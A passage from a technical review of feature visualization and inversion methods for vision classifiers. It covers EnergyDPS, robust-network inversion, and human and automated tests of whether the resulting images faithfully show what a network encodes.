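That competing method is EnergyDPS, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) present in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. It steers a diffusion model directly with the network's activations instead of searching for a prompt. Zhou and colleagues start by asking which collection of images best represents a feature. Let p(x) be the probability of a natural image x and s(x) the feature's activation. They look for the distribution q that is closest to p while having an average activation of at least m. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q.

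The solution is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

The number β is at least zero, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other distribution does better, take any q and compare it with q_β. Substituting the formula for q_β into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β · (average of s under q) + ln Z

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so

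KL(q‖p) ≥ β · (average of s under q) − ln Z

If β is set so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m, any other q that reaches m has a divergence of at least βm − ln Z. For q_β itself, the left side of the first equation is zero, so its divergence equals this bound, the smallest value possible.

For example, suppose images without geese have a prior probability of 0.9 and an activation of 0, and images with geese have a prior probability of 0.1 and an activation of 2. At β = 1, images without geese keep their weight of 0.9, while images with geese get 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. After we divide by Z ≈ 1.64, images with geese have a probability of about 45%. This rises to 86% at β = 2 and 98% at β = 3.

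Suppose also that four fifths of the geese are on grass and one fifth are on snow, and that both kinds of image produce the same activation. At β = 1, geese on grass make up 36% of the images and geese on snow make up 9%, so the ratio is still four to one. Putting all the geese on grass would give the same average activation but raise the divergence from 0.41 to 0.51.

If s(x) is the log-probability of a class, β = 1 gives Bayes' rule. An internal feature's activation is not a log-probability, so no value of β corresponds to Bayes' rule.

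### How Zhou and colleagues classify the biases of other methods

The same framework lets Zhou and colleagues compare existing methods by what they measure, how they enforce a high activation and how they obtain the images. They identify a different bias in each approach:

| Approach | Bias |
|---|---|
| Maximising an activation with penalties | Extreme images, with traces of the penalties |
| Selecting photographs above a cut-off | Many examples that barely pass, and a selection that changes with the cut-off |
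| Optimising a text prompt | Loss of whatever a prompt cannot express |
| Adding a class or text objective | Images that show the added objective instead of the feature |

The first bias arises because the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. If each of an image's 150,528 colour values followed an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image would be all zeros, a uniform grey. But almost every random sample would look like static, with a norm close to 388. An optimiser that looks for the best image can therefore return one that would almost never occur, even if the prior is perfect.

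Zhou and colleagues showed the last bias by guiding a diffusion model with both a feature and a text prompt about a shark. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the prompt-matching score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed greatly. A high activation alone therefore did not guarantee that the image showed the feature. This is a problem for understanding the feature, but not for explaining a class, where the class score is the proper target.

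### Sampling and results on DINOv3

EnergyDPS starts from noise. At each denoising step, the program predicts the finished image and computes the feature's activation on that prediction. It then backpropagates to the noisy image and adds a small change, proportional to β, that raises the activation. This only approximates sampling from q_β, because the exact correction for a noisy image depends on unknown probabilities. The theorem therefore applies to q_β, but not necessarily to the images EnergyDPS produces.

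Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional DINOv3 network. They used features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, and adjusted each method to reach similar activations. The table gives the averages for 100 random features. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automated scores of image quality. The raters saw four images at a time, without the method's name, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images showed a common concept.

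| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The human averages here come from the individual ratings. Zhou and colleagues' summary gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the averages of only the first three raters. EnergyDPS leads in both sets of averages, but MACO and DiffExplainer swap ranks. The size of EnergyDPS's lead also varied between raters. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

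The quality scores are less informative, since a diffusion model trained on photographs should do well on them whatever the network has learned. The raters' scores are more relevant, but they show only that the images convey a clear concept. The study did not test whether the raters' descriptions predicted which new photographs would activate the feature.

The choice of target also matters. GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS images an average rating of 2.24 for 100 random neurons and 2.90 for 100 transcoder features. A better prior evidently does not separate the features that a single neuron mixes.

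An image took 96 seconds on an H100 processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

### Choosing β

The strength β acts like an inverse penalty weight. If it is too low, the samples are ordinary photographs with little connection to the feature. Raising it too far makes them drift away from natural images. Zhou and colleagues measured this drift for one feature as the distance between guided and unguided samples. It was 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2 and 64.7 at 16.2, compared with 0.32 between two unguided sets.

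The choice of activation level can change the interpretation. For another feature, samples with a low activation showed green surfaces and white lines, like a tennis court. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings varied more. Someone who looked only at the samples with the highest activation would probably call this a tennis-ball feature and miss its response to courts.

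The practitioner can choose the target activation m and let it determine β, which is an advantage over setting a penalty weight. If another network's activations are twice as large, doubling the target halves β and leaves the distribution unchanged. Zhou and colleagues used the activations of the four most activating ImageNet photographs as a guide for choosing the target. This makes the setting easier to transfer between networks, but someone still has to decide whether an extreme or a moderate activation represents the feature better.

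Another setting in EnergyDPS is the weighting in its score s(x), which gives 0.3 to the feature's highest activation in the image and 0.7 to its average. Zhou and colleagues found that this weighting suppresses repetitive textures. They also switch off the guidance whenever the activation passes a cap, which prevents extreme images but is another departure from the formula for q_β.

### Content supplied by the generator

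The main objection to learned priors is that a strong generator can add detail the classifier never encoded. Görgün and colleagues raise this objection to methods that use GANs or autoencoders, because a viewer cannot tell which parts of the picture come from the classifier. A similar objection applies to the reference photographs they use themselves.

Under q_β, two images with the same activation keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior, as the geese on grass and snow did. If a network ignores the colour of a goose's feet, the diffusion model will still usually draw them orange. A viewer could then wrongly conclude that the network has learned that geese have orange feet.

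The most direct evidence comes from the 2016 generator study, in which Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. To make the altered copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. They used the same generator with all three networks and obtained mostly normal pictures for the ordinary classes, and cut-up, recoloured or blurry ones for the altered classes. The generator had learned only from normal photographs, so these differences must have come from the classifiers.

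Nguyen and colleagues also asked why some classes, such as "school bus", gave pictures without a clear view of the whole object. Only 2% of the school bus photographs showed such a view. When they moved these photographs into a separate class and trained a new network, the pictures for the new class showed entire buses with wheels and windows, so the generator had not imposed a standard view on the original class.

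Both experiments show that a classifier can override the prior on a property that strongly affects its output. But these classifiers were trained to distinguish normal images from altered ones, or full views from partial ones, so they had to encode the properties being tested. Training an ordinary classifier doesn't require it to encode whether a bird's feathers are sharp or blurred. The objection concerns what the generator adds when a property doesn't affect the classifier's output, which these experiments leave open.

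Pennisi and colleagues accept the objection for GANs, which they say can reveal only biases that already exist in the generator's training data. They argue that a text-guided diffusion model can explore a wider range of images. Their padlock example is more convincing than a realistic padlock would have been, because the generator had no instruction to draw wood. The optimisation must have introduced wood because it raised the padlock score, though details such as the grain may still come from the generator.

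Zhou and colleagues reply that people can readily inspect natural images, and that the network learned from them. They do not equate realism with interpretability, and they acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to. When they replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They conclude that explanations should be understood relative to the chosen prior.

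Unguided samples can be used to estimate how much of the images' content comes from the generator. The ideal distribution q_β differs from p only through the activation. If 90% of the geese have orange feet both with and without guidance, there is no evidence that the feature responds to the colour. If guidance raises the figure to 99%, the feature responds either to orange feet or to something that tends to accompany them. Zhou and colleagues generated the unguided samples needed for this comparison, but measured only the overall distance between the guided and unguided sets.

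## Inverting classifiers trained to be robust

Another way to get readable images is to train the classifier differently and leave the image prior out of the inversion. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that when a network is trained to withstand small worst-case changes to its input, its pixel gradients follow edges and other features that people notice. In 2019, two studies from the same group at MIT inverted such networks without the usual penalties.

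### A minimum over weights of a maximum over images

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most damaging version of it nearby:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ is a change to the image, ε is the maximum length of δ, and E is the average over the training set. Each training step begins with a small inversion. The program holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the image so that the loss rises, shortening δ whenever it is longer than ε. This is called projected gradient descent. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

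*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used ε = 3 and seven steps per image for ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 3, spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, shifts each one by about 0.008, or two levels out of 255. With the seven extra passes, training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

### Why the gradient starts to look like an object

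To a first approximation, the worst change of length ε to the input raises the loss by ε‖∇ₓL‖. Adversarial training therefore penalises large gradients, and the network keeps only the sensitivities whose benefit outweighs this penalty.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses a simple case in which the images of two classes follow bell curves with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best ordinary classifier has the gradient Σ⁻¹μ, which divides each difference between the classes by its variance. A tiny but consistent difference can therefore outweigh a large but variable one. Suppose μ is 3 along a visible direction with variance 9, and 0.3 along a faint direction with variance 0.01. The gradient is 3/9 ≈ 0.33 in the visible direction and 0.3/0.01 = 30 in the faint one, so an optimiser that follows the gradient draws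 almost only the faint pattern.

Robust training leaves μ as it is but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/κ + √(s/κ + s²/4)

where κ gets smaller as ε grows. At κ = 1 the two variances become about 10.9 and 1.1, and both parts of the gradient are about 0.27. The faint direction had 90 times the influence of the visible one, and now they are equal.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, treat natural images as a thin surface within the space of all pixel arrays, since real images do not follow bell curves. Let g be the gradient of the output and g_off its component pointing off the surface. Adding faint random noise with standard deviation σ produces a mean squared change in the output of σ²‖g‖², of which σ²‖g_off‖² comes from the part of the noise that points off the surface. A network is therefore relatively insensitive to off-surface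 noise exactly when little of its gradient points off the surface, and steps along such a gradient tend to keep the image plausible.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training has this effect because it discourages sensitivity in every direction, while the class loss rewards sensitivity only in directions where the training images vary. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) gives a recent example from face recognition, in which the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose and mouth throughout the inversion.

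### Class images without penalties

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, inverted a robust ResNet-50 with the class loss alone:

x̂ = arg min over ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ r of L(f(x), y)

Santurkar and colleagues used no total variation term, feature term or augmentations. The search took 60 steps of size 1 from a starting image x₀ and stayed within a radius r = 40 of it. The resulting images were recognisable and varied, and the paper showed randomly selected examples.

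On ImageNet the images had an Inception score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN and 331.9 for real training images. Their FID, where lower is better, was much worse than BigGAN's, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples. Such images often fool other networks too, so the network that computes the Inception score is very confident about them, which makes the high score weak evidence of realism.

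The starting images also contain information about the class. Santurkar and colleagues shrank the training photographs of each class to a quarter of their width, fitted a bell curve to the pixel values and drew the starting image x₀ from it. A starting image for "goose" already has the typical colours of goose photographs in roughly typical places. With r = 40, the root-mean-square change per colour value is at most about 0.1, so the final image keeps much of this colour pattern. Green around the goose may therefore come from the photographs rather than the classifier.

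Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, then tried to turn zebras into horses by raising the "horse" score. With one type of robustness (a limit on the change to each pixel value instead of on the total length of the change), this did not produce plausible horses, apparently because the network associated horses with blue sky. This is a poor result for image editing, but it is more informative about the network than many of the successes.

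### Inverting activations

Engstrom and colleagues studied representation inversion and feature visualisation using the activations just before the class scores. They took two random photographs and changed the first until its activations matched those of the second. With a standard ResNet-50, the picture still looked almost exactly like the first photograph even though the activations matched. With a robust one, the picture came to resemble the second, whether the search started from another photograph or from noise. This also worked when the second photograph belonged to a class absent from the training data. When they limited the size of the change, a small change was enough to bring the standard network's activations close to the target, but the robust network needed a change much larger than those used in its training.

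To visualise a single activation, they simply maximised it. Different starting images led to the same recognisable pattern, and the test photographs with the highest activation also contained it. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from the starting image or the optimiser.

These were judgements by eye, but Feather and colleagues later tested robust networks in their sorting task. For every adversarially trained network, people recognised the matched images more often than those from its standard counterpart. Images matched at late stages were still hard to recognise, however. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Penalising total variation and limiting pixel values when inverting a standard AlexNet helped, but less than adversarial training did. Among 25 robust networks, the more robust ones did not give significantly more recognisable images (the correlation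 was 0.31).

### Settings that remain

Even without penalties, the optimiser needs a starting image, a radius, a number of steps and a step size. The table also includes the settings Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used for robust versions of CLIP and DINO in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*.

| Study | Target | Starting image | Radius | Steps | Step size |
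|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Class | Random, with the class's typical colours | 40 | 60 | 1 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | One activation | Noise or a photograph | 1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | All activations in the last hidden layer | Noise or a photograph | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Croce and colleagues | Image or text vector | Grey with faint noise | 100 | 500 | 200 at first |

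If pixel values stay between 0 and 1, no two images of this size are more than √150,528 ≈ 388 apart, so a radius of 1,000 has no effect. A radius of 100 does restrict the image, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that it acts as a regulariser. When the starting image is grey, the radius sets a hard limit on the squared norm, which Simonyan and colleagues penalised in 2013.

A radius is easier to transfer between networks than a penalty weight because it is measured in pixel values. But penalties return when part of a picture has to stay the same. To fill in a missing patch, Santurkar and colleagues added a penalty on changes to the rest of the photograph, and they again had to choose its weight λ.

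The main trade-off is now in the choice of the training setting ε. Santurkar and colleagues did not tune it, and doubling it for CIFAR-10 gave almost the same results, but it matters over a wider range. Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients were most like those of a generative model at intermediate levels of robustness. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a small ε to keep accuracy high and calls the resulting network "quasi-robust". Its gradients become more structured as ε increases. Changing ε requires retraining the network, which takes far longer than running another inversion.

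### A clear picture of a different network

Engstrom and colleagues object to regularisers because regularisers make it hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the prior. Robust training removes this difficulty for the robust network by changing what the network learns. Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified 57.90% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the standard one. The robust network that Santurkar and colleagues inverted was 45% accurate.

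Suppose a hospital's classifier detects pneumonia partly by a faint texture that one scanner leaves on its X-rays. A robust network trained on the same X-rays cannot rely on the texture, since a small change to the image would erase it, so its inverted images may show clouded lungs instead. Those images would represent the robust network accurately, but they would not reveal that the hospital's classifier relies on the texture.

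Fine-tuning can keep the two networks closer together. Croce and colleagues started from a finished encoder φ₀ and trained a robust copy φ to minimise

max over small δ of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

so the copy's output for an altered image should match the original's output for the unaltered one. They then reconstructed 100 photographs from each network's vectors and measured, with every network in turn, how similar the reconstructions were to the photographs. CLIP here is a convolutional ConvNeXt, and DINO is a vision transformer.

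| Network inverted | Similarity by CLIP | By robust CLIP | By DINO | By robust DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Robust CLIP | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Reconstructions from the standard networks looked like noise, while those from the robust networks showed the subjects, colours and even small lettering. Images reconstructed from the robust copy of CLIP scored 0.70 under the original CLIP, compared with 0.26 for DINO's noisy images and 0.99 for the original CLIP's own. The robust copy's images therefore capture much but not all of what the original CLIP encodes. The corresponding score for DINO was higher, at 0.82.

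Robust DINO's images often contained a grid of squares, probably because the transformer divides images into patches. Inversions of robust transformers are still uncommon, and some use an image prior again. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) follows Engstrom and colleagues' procedure for DeiT-S and for a transformer designed to be robust, but generates the images with a Deep Image Prior, an untrained network whose structure favours natural-looking images. Some of the images' clarity may therefore come from that network.

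### Robust networks and human categories

A readable picture can also suggest that a robust network categorises objects as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using four robust ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks and two transformers. They searched for BigGAN inputs that produced images one classifier assigned to one class and a second classifier to another, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 of these images in total.

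People agreed with the targeted classifiers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The four figures have to average 50%, because every choice agrees with one classifier in the pair and contradicts the other, so their average is uninformative, but none of the four classifiers did clearly better than the others. A person's choice matched that of the majority of other participants about 86% of the time. When the images had targeted two other classifiers, agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%, still well below the agreement among people.

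Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a network only close to natural images. Inversion usually moves much further from them. They deliberately searched for disagreements, so their results do not show how often an ordinary inversion misleads. Still, a clear image of a lion does not guarantee that the network's "lion" category matches a person's.

### Whether the noise is faithful

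The static that comes from inverting standard networks may accurately show what those networks respond to. Ilyas and colleagues argue that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but are invisible or meaningless to people, and that standard networks use these patterns because training rewards only accuracy. On this view, regularisers hide features that the network relies on.

To test whether such patterns exist, they altered each training image very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

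| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible animal will get the test photographs wrong. The trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless the training changes too.

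The experiment shows that some of the invisible patterns are predictive, but not that all of them are. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. The patterns are also not always meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants guessed the computer's label at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images.

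A standard network's gradient can also contain patterns that do not affect its decisions. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that such gradients can change arbitrarily while the loss and accuracy stay the same. For example, adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g, which could look like anything, to each logit's gradient. An inversion that maximises a logit would then follow ∇g as well as the gradient for the class, but minimising the cross-entropy would avoid this because that loss depends only on the probabilities.

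Unconstrained inversions have made poor training data. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 student on images made with the class loss alone, and it did little better than guessing and far worse than the network trained on randomly relabelled photographs. The two training sets differ in more than their static, since the inversions started from noise and the others from real images. Even so, a predictive pattern in a slightly altered photograph is poor evidence that most of the static in a finished inversion is also predictive.

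## Testing whether the image shows what the network encodes

An image's appearance is not enough to judge whether it is faithful to the network, because an image that looks like static may be accurate and the prior may be what makes another image clear. Some tests of faithfulness need only the network. Others need photographs, human participants or another round of training, but they can rule out much more.

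### The network's own score

A high score for the target class shows that the optimisation worked. The optimiser is designed to raise that score and can do so even with an image that looks like static, so a high score is no evidence about what the picture shows. A low score is more informative. If a strong penalty has stopped "volcano" from being the top-scoring class, the picture does not show what the network classifies as a volcano, even if it looks like one.

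Comparing the synthetic image's score with those of real photographs also helps. Suppose photographs of volcanoes have logits between 10 and 20 and the synthetic image has a logit of 60. The network never produces such values in normal use, so its response to this image may be a poor guide to its behaviour on photographs.

In their experiments on representation inversion, Feather and colleagues set a stricter standard, accepting an image only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of random pairs of training images matched each other. The image had to pass this test on three measures, and the network had to put it in the same class as the original. These conditions exclude failed optimisations, but an image can meet them and still be unrecognisable.

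### Recognition by other networks

Scoring the image with a second network that had no part in the optimisation can filter out quirks of the first. In a linear model, network k gives the class a score of w_k·x, with w_k = s + u_k, where s is shared by all networks and u_k is specific to network k. Inverting network 1 with a squared-norm penalty gives an image proportional to s + u₁. If s, u₁ and u₂ are mutually orthogonal, network 2 gives this image a score proportional to ‖s‖², so the test rewards only what the networks share.

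For a goose, the shared part probably includes beaks and feathers. It may also include patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people, because both networks learned from the same photographs. If network 1 relies on an unusual cue in u₁, including that cue in the image does not help network 2 recognise it. The test therefore favours images that networks in general can classify over images that accurately show one network's peculiarities. DeepInversion and Plug-In Inversion both did well on the test, but that does not establish that their images faithfully show what the inverted network encodes.

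The Inception score is further removed from the network under study:

IS = exp(average over x of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

Here p(y|x) is the set of class probabilities that a separate Inception network gives to image x, and p(y) is their average over all the images. If that network assigns 1,000 images to 1,000 different classes with complete certainty, every divergence is ln 1,000 and the score is 1,000. Static that fools the Inception network could reach this score, about three times that of real photographs. The formula does not include the target class, so swapping the goose and volcano pictures would leave the score unchanged. FID does compare the images with photographs, but it penalises accurate pictures of cues that look unnatural.

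Other networks are better at predicting whether people will recognise an image. Feather and colleagues found that the synthetic images people recognised were generally those that other networks recognised too. However, automated scores of image quality can conflict. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) matched the activations of several networks at once. When those networks were robust transformers, the images looked natural, but classifiers often failed to recognise them. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automated measures of explanation quality with experiments on people, and concluded that the measures did not capture what matters to people.

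### What a single picture hides

Repeating the inversion with several seeds and penalty weights tests whether a pattern depends on a particular starting noise or penalty weight, but not whether it is the only pattern the network recognises. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) cites a 2009 finding by Erhan and colleagues that different random starts usually led to the same final image. Ten seeds may therefore produce much the same image even if the network also responds to very different ones.

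A grocery store, for example, can appear in photographs as rows of fruit, a cashier or a shopfront seen from the car park. An inversion that starts from noise may mix fragments of all three. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave each type of image its own starting point:

1. Pass the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record 4,096 activations for each, from the layer before the class scores.
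2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers, then place the photographs on a two-dimensional map where similar ones are close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster, and start a separate inversion from each average.

For "bell pepper", this produced single red peppers, groups of yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", it produced rows of seats and the outside of the building at night. Two of the grocery store pictures showed mainly fruit, and the network's top predictions for them were "custard apple" and "fig". Checking the network's score would have shown that these pictures were not simply examples of "grocery store".

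The method depends on the training photographs, which supply the initial colours and layout. The researchers chose to produce ten pictures per class, so the method produces ten whether the class has two natural types or twenty. The pictures show that the network can score varied images highly, but the division into ten types comes partly from the clustering.

A network can also treat unreadable images in the same way as a readable one. Feather and colleagues call such images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. At late layers, the activations of a metamer and the original photograph often had a correlation close to 1, but many metamers looked like noise. People's misclassifications had no reliable pattern, so the metamers did not simply look like some other object. The same problem occurred in networks trained without labels or on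 larger datasets. A prior that excludes noise therefore leaves out some of the images that the network treats as equivalent.

Lukas and colleagues made late-layer metamers recognisable by alternating between four CNNs during the optimisation. This probably removes features that matter to only one of the networks. The image is easier to read, but it represents what the four networks have in common, so it is less useful for finding what is peculiar to any one of them.

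### Comparing the picture with strongly activating photographs

A simple check is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and sort them by the score that the inversion maximised. If a synthetic image seems to show dog eyes, the highest-scoring photographs should contain them too. This can correct an interpretation that is too narrow, as it did for the transformer feature that looked like a disco-ball detector.

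Photographs also have a weakness, because cues often occur together in them. Dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so the photographs with the highest activation may not show which of the two matters. Supporters of synthetic images argue that optimisation can separate such cues, since it adds only what raises the activation. If so, people who see synthetic images should predict the network's responses better than people who see photographs.

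### Human prediction tests

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as the gain in correct predictions that it brings:

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on the internal channels of a CNN. They used GoogLeNet and made synthetic images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very weakly, either all synthetic or all photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23.

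*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested 323 online participants and two experts on a task closer to finding what causes an activation, like the one Fel and colleagues later used to test MACO. Participants saw nine reference images, or none, and chose which of two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a square, had the higher activation. One square was placed where it left the activation highest, and the other where it left the activation lowest.

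*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the earlier task to 767 units from nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. The table gives the accuracies; guessing would score 50%.

| Study | Choice between | With synthetic images | With photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Two photographs | 82% | 92% |
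| Same, second experiment | Two photographs | 72% | 91% |
| Same, with one reference image | Two photographs | 64% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | Two covered copies | 67% | 66–67% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Two photographs | Lower for all seven CNNs; not tested for the two ViTs | About 80% |

Synthetic images clearly helped people in the 2020 study, who did little better than guessing without reference images. But photographs helped more, and people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than beginners, and carefully selected channels gave only slightly higher accuracy than random ones.

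Photographs may have had an advantage because the new images were photographs too, so participants could match whole scenes. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict behaviour on natural images. The covering task removes most of this advantage, since both choices come from the same photograph. In that task the two kinds of reference image were about equally useful, but neither helped much. People were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% of the time without references. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given about 63%.

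Participants also disagreed with one another about the covered photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa never exceeded about 0.40, and people who saw synthetic images were relatively inconsistent. Fel and colleagues later found a clearer benefit from MACO images in a similar task but did not test photographs as references.

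Choosing the settings was also a problem in the 2023 study. Researchers had developed the method mainly on GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the number of steps and the strength of one regulariser to each CNN. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. People's accuracy with synthetic images tended to be lower for networks that classified ImageNet better. This may be because the newer networks are harder to interpret, or because the settings that weren't adapted suit them less well. A robust ResNet-50 gave more useful synthetic images than a standard one, but photographs were far more useful for both.

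In all these experiments, participants chose between extreme cases. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance for the two networks they tested. An image that maximises a unit's activation may therefore do little to explain the unit's more moderate responses.

### A flaw in the two-photograph task

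Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can do well on this task without understanding the unit. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about what activates the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32. They could rule out one choice because it resembled the weakly activating references.

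The new baselines reverse the order of the two networks. In 2023, the ResNet-50 scored 83% with photographs and the ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but the ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 about 23 above its own. Borowski and colleagues also tested people without any weakly activating references, and photographs still did better than synthetic images, so elimination probably does not explain the advantage of photographs.

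Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others, in which people either clicked where a feature appears in a new photograph or described it in words. Participants saw a synthetic MACO image together with nine photographs and heat maps, so the results do not show how much the MACO image helped. The results do suggest that people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Among six vision transformers, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest average score for location (71, compared with 86 for a vision transformer of similar size trained with labels).

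Human tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) automates the task with a measure of image similarity. It uses photographs because synthetic images had repeatedly done worse in tests with people. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses strongly activating photographs rather than synthetic images for the same reason.

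These results do not transfer directly to class inversion, because most of them concern internal units, whose meaning participants had to work out. People already know what a volcano is, so they may predict a volcano score correctly without learning anything from the picture. Researchers testing a class image should therefore ask participants about a particular cue, such as whether the smoke or the shape of the mountain matters more to the score.

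### Networks with a planted feature

With an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct picture in advance. But a researcher can train a network to use a known cue and check whether inversion reveals it. Nguyen and colleagues ran tests of this kind with cut-up, recoloured and blurred classes, and the generated pictures mostly showed the alterations.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, planted a flaw in a weapon detector. They trained a small classifier on top of CLIP with all photographs of assault rifles labelled "non-weapon". The detector then missed every rifle while recognising 99.3% of other weapons. A picture of CLIP's rifle feature clearly showed a rifle, but it would not have been enough to find the flaw, because it showed what activates the feature and not how the detector uses it. An auditor would also have to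 measure how the feature affects the detector's decision.

Recovering a planted cue shows that a method can reveal that kind of cue with the settings used, but not that another network has no hidden cues. Failure is often more useful, because it shows what the method can miss. If total variation erases a faint grid that the researcher planted, the absence of a grid from other pictures made with the same penalty is weak evidence that those networks don't encode one.

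### Changing the picture without changing the predictions

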